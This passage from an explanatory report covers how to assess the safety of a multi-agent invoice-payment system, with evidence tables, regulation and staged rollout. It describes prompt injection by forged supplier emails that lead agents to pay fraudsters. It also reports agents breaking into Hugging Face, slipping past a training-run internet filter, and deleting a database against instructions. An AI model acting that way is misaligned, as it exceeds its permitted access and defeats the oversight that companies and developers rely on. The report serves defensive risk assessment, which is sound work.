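In 2011 they suggested treating such evidence as a probability that the software has no relevant fault. If the assessor is 99% sure that the payment check is faultless, the chance that it ever lets through an unconfirmed account is at most 1%, whether the company makes a thousand payments or a million. A limit of 1 failure in 1,000 payments, established by testing, would allow a thousand failures in a million payments. But the 99% figure also needs evidence, and they complained that nobody was collecting data on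 how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

The proof also covers only the stated claim. The payment agent could still pay a confirmed supplier twice, or pay $9,200 instead of $2,900, so the company would have to test for those errors in the usual way.

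## What evidence is available to an assessor

An assessor can count failures in test runs of the invoice system, but much of what they know about its parts comes from the companies that made them. If a software vendor sold the company its records agent, for example, the vendor might offer anything from one sentence on its website to a full set of test records, and these can support very different safety claims.

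### Ranking the evidence

Evidence is more valuable when what was tested closely resembles the system the company will run, and when the assessor can check more of the work. Seven common kinds of evidence rank as follows on these criteria, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show about the records agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's statement | The vendor has made a claim that the company can hold it to | Whether the claim is true |
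| Compliance certificate | The vendor had certain controls over its own staff and data when an auditor looked | How the agent acts |
| System card | The developer considered the risks on the card | Risks and results that the developer left out |
| Test results with methods | The agent failed at a certain rate on known cases | Whether the vendor chose easy cases |
| Independent tests | The same, from someone with less reason to want a good result | Whether the tested version had the company's tools and permissions |
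| Assessor's own tests | How the agent behaves with the company's tools, permissions and other agents | Rare failures, and attacks that nobody thought of |
| Operating records | How the assembled system has performed on real work | Failures that nobody noticed, and attacks that have not happened yet |

A system card is a document in which a developer describes an AI system and summarises its safety tests. The summary is much less useful than the test methods. Suppose the vendor reports that its agent resisted 99% of malicious instructions. An assessor who reads the methods might find that the agent could read the register but not edit it during the test, and that every malicious instruction came in a user's message. The company's agent can edit the register and receives notes from three other agents, so the 99% figure is not evidence of how it will behave in the company's system.

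Operating records rank highest partly because they can include situations that no test covered. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, points out that agents combine tools, sub-agents and data sources while running. The conditions behind an incident may therefore never have existed during testing.

This ranking of evidence has exceptions. If nobody attacked the system for six months, the records from those months are weaker evidence about forged emails than one week of deliberate attacks by the assessor. Evidence also ranks lower if the assessor cannot see it. When a vendor keeps the results of an independent test secret, the company has only the vendor's statement that the test took place.

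### Certificates and tests of the bare model

Data-security certificates are the easiest evidence to get. The usual ones are SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor examines how a service company protects its customers' data, and ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for such documents for 30 agent products and found at least one compliance standard for 25 of them.

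A security auditor checks, for example, whether the vendor encrypts stored data and closes the accounts of staff who leave. The fraud that starts with a stranger's email would not breach either control, because nobody steals a password, the data stays encrypted, and every agent uses an account it has permission to use. The vendor could pass its audit every year while its agent entered fraudsters' accounts in the register.

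The certificate is better evidence on other questions, such as whether an intruder could copy suppliers' bank details from the vendor's servers. It may also affect who pays for a loss, but that has no bearing on how likely the loss is. ISO/IEC 42001 seems more relevant because it covers how an organisation manages AI, but it certifies the management process, not the behaviour of a particular agent.

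A test of the bare model, without tools or a harness, gives some evidence about the component that produces the agent's decisions, but the results may not carry over to the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests when they work as agents than when they work as chatbots. A model's record of refusing such requests in conversation may therefore make the agent look safer than it is.

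The harness also affects how well a model respects boundaries. In the HarnessAudit-Bench results, GPT-5.4 did much worse in one harness than in another, so a test with no harness could not have predicted both scores.

Bad results from a model tested without tools are more informative than good ones. If the model follows instructions hidden in a document, the company has little reason to expect better once the model can edit the register. One thorough test of a model can also serve many buyers, since almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

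### What developers publish about their agents

For the Index, Staufer and colleagues chose general-purpose agents that the public can use without programming skills and that have many users or come from a major developer. The 30 products are 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in all, using public information up to 31 December 2025. They tried some of the products' interfaces but ran no experiments.

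The researchers did not count a test of the underlying model as a test of the agent, or a general compliance audit as third-party testing. They sent each developer a draft and allowed four weeks for corrections. About 23% replied, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%). The share of missing entries was highest for business platforms (66%), which a finance department would be most likely to buy, followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%).

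The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents and could document it for only three. By contrast, nine agents had published scores on capability tests. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents operate with the highest levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four of these disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

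Those four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) are also the only ones that Staufer and colleagues credit with agent-specific system cards. Elsewhere in the paper, they mention only two dedicated cards, for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They may be using two different definitions. The Index's entry for Claude Code, for instance, refers to a section on agentic misuse in the card for the model, Opus 4.5, not to a separate card for the product.

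Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. This reflects openness more than safety, because one field lists known incidents, and Claude Code's entry is a cyber-espionage campaign that used the product. A developer that publishes nothing about incidents could look better to a careless reader.

### Unpublished tests and missing tests

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" in a field when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed there was nothing to find. A developer that ran 10,000 safety tests and kept the results private would therefore get the same "None found" as one that ran no tests. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations.

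The figure of 25 out of 30 is therefore the number of agents whose safety results an outsider cannot look up, not an estimate of how many developers skipped testing. The low response to the researchers' emails does not settle whether developers tested their agents either, because a developer may have results and prefer not to discuss them with academics.

A customer can often learn more than the Index's researchers could, since a vendor that wants a sale may share test results under a confidentiality agreement. The assessor should keep using the same two labels, both of which mean that the assessor has no evidence yet. If the vendor replies that it has never tested the records agent with hostile notes, the entry is "none", and somebody has to run that test. If the vendor does not reply, the entry stays "none found", and the assessor can keep asking.

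The Index is also getting out of date. In late August 2026 its website still showed the 2025 edition, although the researchers accept corrections. At least one total appears to have changed since publication. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives 198 empty fields out of 1,350, while the paper and the website give 227. Anyone who uses these numbers should note which version they come from, and check the vendor's current documents before concluding that an agent has no system card.

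### How control and evidence are split among suppliers

Staufer and colleagues use Breeze, a product from the business-software company HubSpot, to show why no single company can supply all the evidence. A customer creates an agent by filling in a template. HubSpot's software then selects an OpenAI model, and the agent works with the customer's data and tools. The customer chooses which actions need a person's approval. Actions need approval by default, but an agent that starts when a record changes can run without approval.

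| Party | In the HubSpot case | Evidence it can hold | What it cannot normally see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI | Tests of the model | The customer's template, tools and data |
| Agent builder | HubSpot | Tests of the templates and built-in protections | Everything its customers do with their agents |
| Tool supplier | The operator of any outside service the agent uses | The service's code and its log of calls | Why the agent made a call |
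| Deployer | The customer | The agent's settings, permissions and operating records | How the model behaves in the developer's own tests |

HubSpot reports that the security firm PacketLabs carried out a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system. It also names the software it uses to protect the model and lists certificates such as SOC 2. But Staufer and colleagues found no methods or results from the penetration test. An independent test may well have taken place, but customers who rely on the published material have no evidence of it beyond HubSpot's own statement.

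The customer can fill some gaps alone. The researchers found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent that is running, but a customer could, for example, start an agent on a harmless task, try to stop it, and record how long that takes. Tests like this would not reveal how the model came to follow a malicious instruction, or whether OpenAI had seen the same fault before.

ChatGPT Agent is a simpler case because OpenAI makes both the model and the harness and can see the environment in which the agent runs. OpenAI therefore holds most of the evidence, although it has limited control over outside tools and websites. Most builders in the Index depend on someone else's model, so they cannot combine the evidence in this way.

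The number of parties holding evidence grows quickly when a company assembles several agents. Suppose the invoice company bought its four agents from four builders, each with its own model developer and outside tool supplier. Twelve suppliers and the company itself would then each hold part of the evidence. None of the suppliers would have run this intake agent together with this records agent, so even if they handed over everything they had, the company would have to produce the evidence about that handoff itself.

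### Failures that nobody reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes systematic evaluations of agents' reliability as limited and lacking in standardisation. Without a standard, an assessor cannot easily compare two vendors' reported failure rates. Some faults, such as relying on outdated information, may appear only in real use. Researchers studied earlier kinds of multi-agent software for decades, but it is unclear how far their findings apply to agents built on language models.

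Bengio and colleagues also found little evidence from deployed systems about agents that collude or that fail together because they share a model. METR has since described a detailed case of unplanned coordination in its investigation of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But those agents were under evaluation, so the case does not show how often agents coordinate this way in ordinary business work.

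Incident collections are the nearest thing to public operating records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026, and separates events that harmed someone from those that only showed that harm was possible.

| Type of record | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
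| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that became public through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 92 recorded failures without an attacker, 87 (95%) ended in real harm. This percentage cannot be applied to all such failures because, as Kumar and colleagues note, people seldom report controls that hold. When a permission check stops an agent from deleting a database, for example, the company has little reason to tell anyone. The sources do not describe how the controls performed in 390 of the 487 records, and the agent's tool access is unknown in all 487.

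An assessor therefore cannot use the registry to estimate how well a safeguard works. Suppose the clerk in the invoice system stops 19 fraudulent payments in a year and misses one, and a newspaper reports the one. The public record would contain a single case, in which human approval failed. The company's records would show that approval worked 19 times out of 20, but only if someone logged each refusal and later confirmed that the payment was fraudulent.

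The registry's percentages also depend heavily on who publishes. A generative AI system took the harmful or potentially harmful action in 336 of the records, and 24% of those involved real harm. One security researcher's website was the main source for 75 of the 336. Without those 75, the share with real harm rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. Kumar and colleagues warn against using any of these figures as a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running without an incident.

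Near-miss reports would help, but an assessor could not calculate a failure rate from them. Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, whose reports cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen overall. To calculate a rate, a company needs to count its runs as well as its failures.

The registry is more useful as a source of test cases. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests in which an attacker hides an instruction in a tool's output. An assessor who used only that set would never test for failures that happen without an attacker. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions to make no changes. In a similar test of the invoice system, the assessor would tell the records agent not to change the register during an audit, then give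 it an ordinary request to update a supplier.

Assessors should use the registry's labels with some caution. A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, so the researchers could not measure how often two people would independently agree. The researchers' employer also sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they looked for.

### What the law can compel

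The EU AI Act could give some assessors evidence that suppliers do not volunteer. It puts the heaviest duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, meaning the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the system's design, its interaction with other software, its test methods and results, and arrangements for human oversight.

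The technical documentation would supply much of the evidence missing from the Index, but not necessarily to a customer. Public authorities can demand it. A customer is entitled to instructions for use, which must include the system's level of accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could create a risk.

Article 25 requires a provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The rule exempts suppliers who publish components other than general-purpose AI models under a free and open-source licence. This exemption could cover many public tool servers, so providers that use them may have to examine the code themselves.

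These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

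Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on them. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The documentation describes the model's abilities and limits, so an agent builder still has to test what happens once the model has tools.

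The Act can apply to a system built from several suppliers' agents if its use is high-risk. A company that combines four vendors' agents to screen job applicants, and runs the combined system under its own name, would probably count as the provider. It would then have to document the whole system and make a written agreement with each vendor.

The invoice system would probably fall outside these rules, because paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses. Even if the system were high-risk, the duty to cooperate probably would not apply to a supplier with its own billing agent, because the supplier runs the agent for its own purposes and does not provide it to the company as a component.

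In the United States, Illinois imposes an audit duty on large frontier developers, the biggest companies that train the most advanced models. In the HubSpot case, this duty would apply to the model developer, not to HubSpot, the tool suppliers or the customer. It does not cover an assembled system as a whole, even if every agent in it runs on an audited developer's model. An assessor who wants to rely on an audit should check when the duty takes effect, which period the audit covers, and whether the auditor tested any agents or only reviewed the developer's procedures.

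A contract is therefore the invoice company's surest way to get evidence from a vendor. The contract could entitle the company to the test methods and results for the version it buys, and to new results whenever the vendor changes the model. The company has the most bargaining power before it signs.

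## Deciding what to do when the evidence falls short

Even with a good contract, some of the evidence will arrive late or not at all, and the company will still have to decide whether to switch on the invoice system. The assessor should first write down which claims lack support and why, because a missing test, a vendor that doesn't reply and a bad result call for different responses.

### The gap register

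A gap register has one row for each safety claim. These hypothetical entries describe the invoice system after its first round of tests.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence held | If the claim is false | Who can supply the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments go only to accounts that suppliers have confirmed | Proof that no agent can change an account or choose a different one | None; the permissions analysis suggests that a stranger's email could do it | A fraudster gets money that the bank can rarely recover | The company |
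| Fewer than 1 payment in 1,000 is a duplicate or for the wrong amount | 2,995 clean runs of the whole system | 600 clean runs since the records agent's model last changed | The company overpays suppliers and has to ask for the money back | The company |
| The vendor announces every change to the records agent's model | A contract term and past notices | None found | Old test results stop applying without anyone knowing | The vendor |
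| The clerk catches altered requests on an ordinary day | A test with planted requests | The clerk caught 12 of 30 | Large fraudulent payments go through | The company |
| Suppliers' bank details stay inside the company | Proof that no agent with web access can obtain them | None | A leak that nobody can undo | The company |

The clerk's row differs from the others because the evidence exists and contradicts the claim. More tests of the same approval screen would probably confirm the bad result, so the company has to improve the screen or stop counting the clerk as a safeguard.

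Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is a simpler tool for the same purpose. It has seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent keeps a clear record of its actions, and lists the unmet items as "mitigations that need consideration". It is a reasonable way to start a discussion, but companies can answer "yes" without providing evidence. For example, a company that had sent its agent a single malicious email could truthfully answer that it had tested for such attacks.

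### Removing tools and permissions

The most reliable response is usually to remove whatever makes the claim hard to support. If the records agent cannot edit bank details, the assessor no longer needs to test how it reacts to thousands of differently worded notes. Checking the agent's credentials is enough, provided that no other component would make the edit on its behalf.

In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, writes that an agent reconciling invoices may read financial records and propose corrections, but should need separate authorisation to change a vendor's bank details or issue a payment. He adds that tools, credentials and access controls have to enforce this distinction, because an instruction in the prompt cannot.

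The drawback is staff time. If the company has 300 suppliers and each changes banks once every two years, staff would handle about 150 changes a year. At ten minutes for each phone call and edit, that is about two hours a month, which is little time for removing the most damaging fraud. Removing the payment agent's ability to pay would be a far greater loss, since payment is the purpose of the system.

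The change also fails if the employee who now edits the register copies new account numbers from the intake agent's notes. That employee would be a confused deputy, as the records agent was. The company therefore has to change the procedure as well as the permission, so that staff phone the supplier on the number in the signed contract before they edit the register.

Sometimes the company can do without the agent. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. Reid and colleagues similarly advise against using an autonomous agent where a fixed workflow would do. If a payment needs only an invoice number, a supplier number and an amount, the company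 can submit it with an ordinary script, which an assessor can read.

### The risk-assessment bottleneck

Companies often limit what their agents can do because their approval process leaves them no other choice. A conventional risk assessment lists every activity, the harm it could do and the control that prevents it. For a script that reads an invoice, finds the supplier and submits a payment, the list has three entries. The invoice agents, however, can use five outside tools in any order, so a task with ten tool calls could follow 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, different sequences, even ignoring differences in what the emails and payments contain.

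Reid and colleagues report that this bottleneck causes many systems to stall or become narrower. Narrow systems can still be valuable, for example when they make one kind of decision many thousands of times. But a general "digital worker", which might handle both invoices and travel bookings, cannot get through such a process.

An assessor can avoid part of the problem by listing outcomes instead of activities. The 9.8 million sequences are too many to write down, but calculating effective permissions produces a short list of what they could cause. If the worst outcome on the list is an overpayment to a genuine supplier, the assessor may be able to approve the system without knowing which sequence would cause it. This works only for harms that someone has thought to include.

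Reid and colleagues raise two other possibilities. The first is to approve each plan instead of the agent. The coordinator might propose to read invoice 1047, look up the supplier and pay $3,200, and nothing would happen until someone agreed. The approver would judge one specific list of steps, which is what conventional risk assessment is good at.

However, an agent can depart from its plan when a tool returns something unexpected, and this ability to adapt is much of the reason for using one. Reid and colleagues describe a technique for preventing data leaks that would help here. The planning agent writes a script, and a separate program runs it and blocks any flow of data to an unauthorised destination. The approver then sees the steps that will actually run, although the system becomes less adaptable. The volume of plans is harder to deal with, since reviewing 200 a day at three minutes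 each would take ten hours.

The second possibility is to treat the agent like an apprentice, who starts with supervised work and earns more freedom through a good record. The main objection, which Reid and colleagues raise themselves, is that nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable, so it would not be accountable in the way an apprentice is.

That objection is correct, but the agent's record is still evidence of how it performs. Engineers rely on years of safe operation when they judge a lift, even though nobody can punish a lift. The company has to supply accountability separately, by naming a person who answers for the agent's actions.

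The comparison with an apprentice has a more practical weakness, because an apprentice remains the same person while a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight. A flaw in one specification also appears in every copy that runs from it, so promoting one agent may mean promoting fifty with the same flaw. A record should therefore count only for the version that produced it and the kind of work it covers. Approving plans individually suits rare, high-stakes tasks, which provide too few cases to build a record.

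### Assuming the worst about what is unknown

Some evidence is missing because another organisation will not disclose it. The assessor can assume the worst plausible answer in each case and see whether the decision changes. For example, if the vendor does not say when it updates the records agent's model, the assessor might assume that the model changes every week and disregard any test more than a week old.

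This method also shows which questions are worth pursuing. Suppose nobody knows whether a supplier's billing agent forwards the company's questions to a third firm. If the intake agent sends only invoice numbers, the company might accept the arrangement either way and stop asking. If the intake agent also sends contract terms, the answer matters, and the company should withhold those terms until it knows.

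An assessor who makes enough worst-case assumptions can make any system look unacceptable. Assuming that every agent is hostile, every log is incomplete and every employee is careless would also rule out the company's existing process, in which people read the emails and make the payments. The assessor should therefore compare the system's potential losses with those of the existing process. If staff already pay a fraudster once every two years, a system that might do so equally often is not obviously worse.

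But people make mistakes more slowly than agents. A deceived employee might send two payments before lunch, while an agent could send fifty within an hour. Any comparison of people and agents has to cover the size of the possible loss as well as how often fraud succeeds.

### Approving in stages

The company can approve a small version of the system and extend it if nothing goes wrong. ASD recommends deploying in phases, gradually increasing access and autonomy, and continuously evaluating the system to decide when to expand it or cut it back. Before each expansion, Karliner would require evidence that the agent stays within its permissions under realistic attack, that the surrounding software detects and stops attempted violations, and that the procedures for shutting the agent down and revoking its credentials work.

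Suppose the first stage covers 60 suppliers and 400 payments a month. A month without a wrong payment gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate of about 0.75%, which is too high to support the claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000. The 2,995 error-free payments needed to support it would take seven and a half months, and the count would restart if the vendor changed the model. The first stage mainly helps by limiting how much the company can lose while it slowly gathers evidence.

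The stage also needs a stopping rule, such as pausing the system at the third duplicate or incorrect payment in a month. If the true error rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of three or more errors in 400 independent payments is less than 1%, so the rule will rarely stop a good system. If the rate is 1 in 100, the chance is about 76%, so a system ten times worse than the target would still get through the month about one time in four. A stricter rule would catch it more often but also stop more good systems.

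The company may be reluctant to follow the rule. By the third error, it may have dismissed temporary staff or promised savings to its board, and the manager who bought the system will be tempted to call the errors special cases. Someone outside that manager's department should therefore have the authority to pause the system.

Stopping also has to be safe. ASD recommends that agents halt and refer uncertain cases to people by default, and that developers keep earlier versions so that a company can restore one. When the payment agent halts, it should hold any unsent payments, even though some suppliers will then be paid late. Restoring an earlier version does not recover money the agent has already sent.

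### Arguing a safety case with its doubts stated

The claim in a safety case should be narrow, such as "For the next three months, with these 60 suppliers, no agent can send money to an account that the supplier has not confirmed." The assessor then divides it into smaller claims, gives the evidence for each one, and states what could make it false.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Assessor's estimate |
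|---|---|---|---|
| Only finance staff can change bank details | Credentials and register settings | Another forgotten administrator account | 1% |
| Every payment goes to the account in the register | Code of the payment software | A second connection to the bank | 2% |
| Staff confirm each change by phone | Written procedure and call records | Someone skips a call on a busy day | 5% |

The chance that the argument has a flaw, meaning that at least one of the smaller claims is false, is at most 1% + 2% + 5% = 8%, whether or not the doubts are related. The chance of a fraud is lower, because somebody would also have to find the flaw and use it. The table also shows where more work would help most. Checking the call records every week might reduce the largest doubt, while another month of testing the language model would leave all three unchanged.

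The percentages are opinions, and an assessor whose client wants to launch may write 1% where 10% would be fairer. A long, well-organised document can also persuade readers who never check the evidence behind it. The company should therefore pay someone else to try to find flaws in the safety case, perhaps by searching for that second connection to the bank. The case also needs an expiry date, since every row describes the system on a particular day.

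Safety cases can also cover the period before a model reaches any customer, which is the subject of *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026).

### Contracts, certification and insurance

The company can arrange for someone else to bear part of a loss. Where several organisations' agents interact under a shared agreement, Reid and colleagues expect the agreement to cover liability and dispute resolution. But vendors usually limit what they will pay. If the records agent's vendor limits its liability to one year's fees of $30,000 and a fraud costs $100,000, the company still loses $70,000, plus its legal costs.

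Certification can make such claims easier to settle. According to Reid and colleagues, AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, requires companies to log an agent's whole chain of actions. After a wrong payment, these logs could help show whether the vendor's agent or the company's own settings caused it. But they would not show before launch that the records agent will refuse a forged request, so the certificate cannot replace the missing tests.

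An insurance policy could cover some of the remaining $70,000, and the insurer may also insist on useful controls, such as a limit on daily payments. But insurers need to know how often losses occur, and they can't calculate that rate from public incident records. The company should therefore expect high prices or broad exclusions, and should check whether the policy covers a payment that an authorised agent made in the normal way.

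These arrangements don't make the failure less likely, and a company that expects compensation may take less care. The arrangements also sometimes protect the wrong party. If the agents leak suppliers' bank details, compensating the company doesn't help a supplier whose account a criminal then uses.

### Accepting the risk, refusing or pausing

Reid and colleagues note that an organisation may accept a higher failure rate and use fewer controls where the potential harm is minor. The 600 clean runs in the gap register put the 95% upper limit for duplicate and incorrect payments at about 0.5%, or two of the company's 400 monthly payments. If the average payment is $700, the company would overpay about $1,400 a month at that limit, and suppliers would probably return most of it. Waiting for another 2,395 clean runs could easily cost more than the overpayments.

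A named person should accept the risk in writing, for a fixed period. The calculation also has to suit the kind of harm. An average loss of $1,400 a month is useful for assessing misread invoices but not deliberate fraud, which may cost nothing for two years and then $100,000 in a week. The company can accept only its own losses, not those of suppliers whose bank details might leak, because the suppliers have not agreed to the risk.

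Refusal is the right response when a failure would be severe and irreversible, and the company can't enforce any limit that would make it less so. But people then have to keep doing the work, and the company learns little about how the agents would perform. Some employees may also start using agents of their own that nobody has assessed.

A pause suits a system that is already running, or one whose missing evidence should arrive soon. It needs a condition for restarting, such as "when the vendor has supplied its test methods and the clerk catches at least 27 of 30 planted requests". Without one, impatient senior staff are likely to end the pause before the evidence arrives.

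### What official guidance recommends

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, calls on organisations to weigh the likelihood and impact of harm from each use against its benefits. Impact depends on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether its actions are reversible. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the system's complexity and the use of outside vendors whose products the organisation cannot inspect. Because nobody can anticipate every risk, the framework recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring.

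One of its case studies comes from Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers.

| Tier | Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do | Possible equivalent in the invoice system |
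|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets | Acts once the user confirms; a reviewer later audits a sample | Answering a question about an invoice |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve | Submitting a payment |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes | Nothing | Changing bank details |

Sorting requests into tiers is a practical way to approve part of a system while the evidence about the rest is still weak. But Dayos questionably puts access requests in tier 1 as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access within a minute but can't take back files that someone copied in the meantime. The case study gives an annual saving of $121,000 in licence fees but no error rate, so it is better evidence of how to sort requests than of how safe the result was.

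ASD and its partner agencies are stricter. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices and test methods mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

Their guidance includes a scenario similar to the invoice system. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

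The difference between the two documents matters most when evidence is missing. IMDA's approach needs at least a rough estimate of likelihood, which the assessor may not have. ASD's rule depends mainly on how much damage a task could do, so an assessor can apply it without test results, but it would also exclude some systems that are safe enough.

Even a task that sounds harmless can fail ASD's test. In August, ASD (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while working on its user's request. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not reverse it.

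Read strictly, ASD's rule would exclude the invoice system, because supplier payments are not low-risk. But in the same guidance, ASD explains how to control high-impact actions by requiring a person to approve each one first. For moderate-stakes actions, ASD suggests approval by several agents. That advice deserves some caution, because language models often make the same mistakes.

### How OpenAI has acted under uncertainty

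AI developers face similar decisions about their own models. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI treated that coding model as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution, making it the company's first launch in that category. A developer that does this in effect assumes the worst, applying stricter safeguards before anyone has shown that the model needs them.

OpenAI also put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, on hold after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The run was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI also described significant engineering costs, delayed research, and staff moved to security and safety work, as Karliner notes. OpenAI restarted the run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

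A wider pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. It also reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. That condition does not specify what evidence would justify the confidence, so an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI had met it.

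Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. As in the case of the clerk who caught 12 of 30 requests, OpenAI was responding to a bad result rather than a lack of evidence.

All these decisions concern OpenAI's own models, whose training it controls and can stop. The invoice company can only choose which agents to use and what they may do. A "High" classification for hacking ability also doesn't show whether the records agent will treat a forged email as genuine.

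### The decision on the invoice system

The company decides to go ahead with 60 suppliers for three months. It first removes the records agent's permission to edit bank details. It also stops the agent from adding suppliers, since every new entry includes a bank account.

This alone would not prevent the fraud, because the payment tool accepts any account number, including one from a forged note. Effective permissions were calculated on the assumption that payments go to the account in the register. The company also adds the conventional software that uses the supplier number to look up each account. No agent now needs to see the bank details in the register, so the company also hides them from the records agent.

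The hypothetical decision record reads as follows.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Bank details | Only finance staff can see or change them in the register, and they phone the supplier before each change |
| Payments | The payment agent gives an invoice number, a supplier number and an amount; software looks up the account |
| Notes file | The payment agent can read the file but not write to it |
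| First month | The clerk approves every payment |
| Second and third months | Payments of up to $5,000 need no approval, up to a total of $20,000 a day for all agents together |
| Monitoring | Every Friday, an accountant compares payments with invoices |
| Stopping rule | The system stops after one payment to an unconfirmed account, or after three duplicate or incorrect payments in a month |
| Person responsible | The head of accounts payable |
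| Authority to stop the system | The head of internal audit |
| Expiry | After three months, or when any model, tool or permission changes |

In the first month, about 20 payments a day at six minutes each will take the clerk two hours. The payments average $14,000 a day, so the $20,000 limit should not often delay a genuine one. If the accountant finds every error on Friday, the possible loss from unapproved payments stays within the $100,000 calculated earlier.

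Making the notes file read-only for the payment agent is the weakest of these changes. It reduces the directed links through the file from twelve to nine and prevents the payment agent from altering the notes it acted on. But three of the nine links still lead to the payment agent, so text from a stranger's email can still reach it. The company keeps this route because the payment agent gets its invoice numbers from the file, and the same text could reach the agent through the coordinator anyway.

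If the new software works and the staff make their phone calls, a forged email can no longer cause a payment to a stranger's account. It might still lead the company to pay a genuine supplier money it does not owe. The company can usually recover that money, unless the supplier sent the email.

The record also lists the claims that remain unproven:

- **Duplicate and incorrect payments are rarer than 1 in 1,000.** The evidence supports a limit of only about 1 in 200. The head of accounts payable accepts this risk for three months.
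- **The clerk catches altered requests.** The last test contradicted this claim, so the company does not count the clerk's approval as a safeguard until a new test with a better screen.
- **Outside text cannot cause a payment.** The route through the notes file remains open, and the company relies on the account lookup and the daily total to limit the damage.
- **Suppliers' bank details cannot leak.** The intake agent still reads account numbers printed on invoices and can still fetch web pages. The assessor recommends switching off web access until the company has a list of approved addresses.
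- **The vendor announces model changes.** The vendor has not replied, so the company repeats a short set of tests every week and stops the system if the results change.
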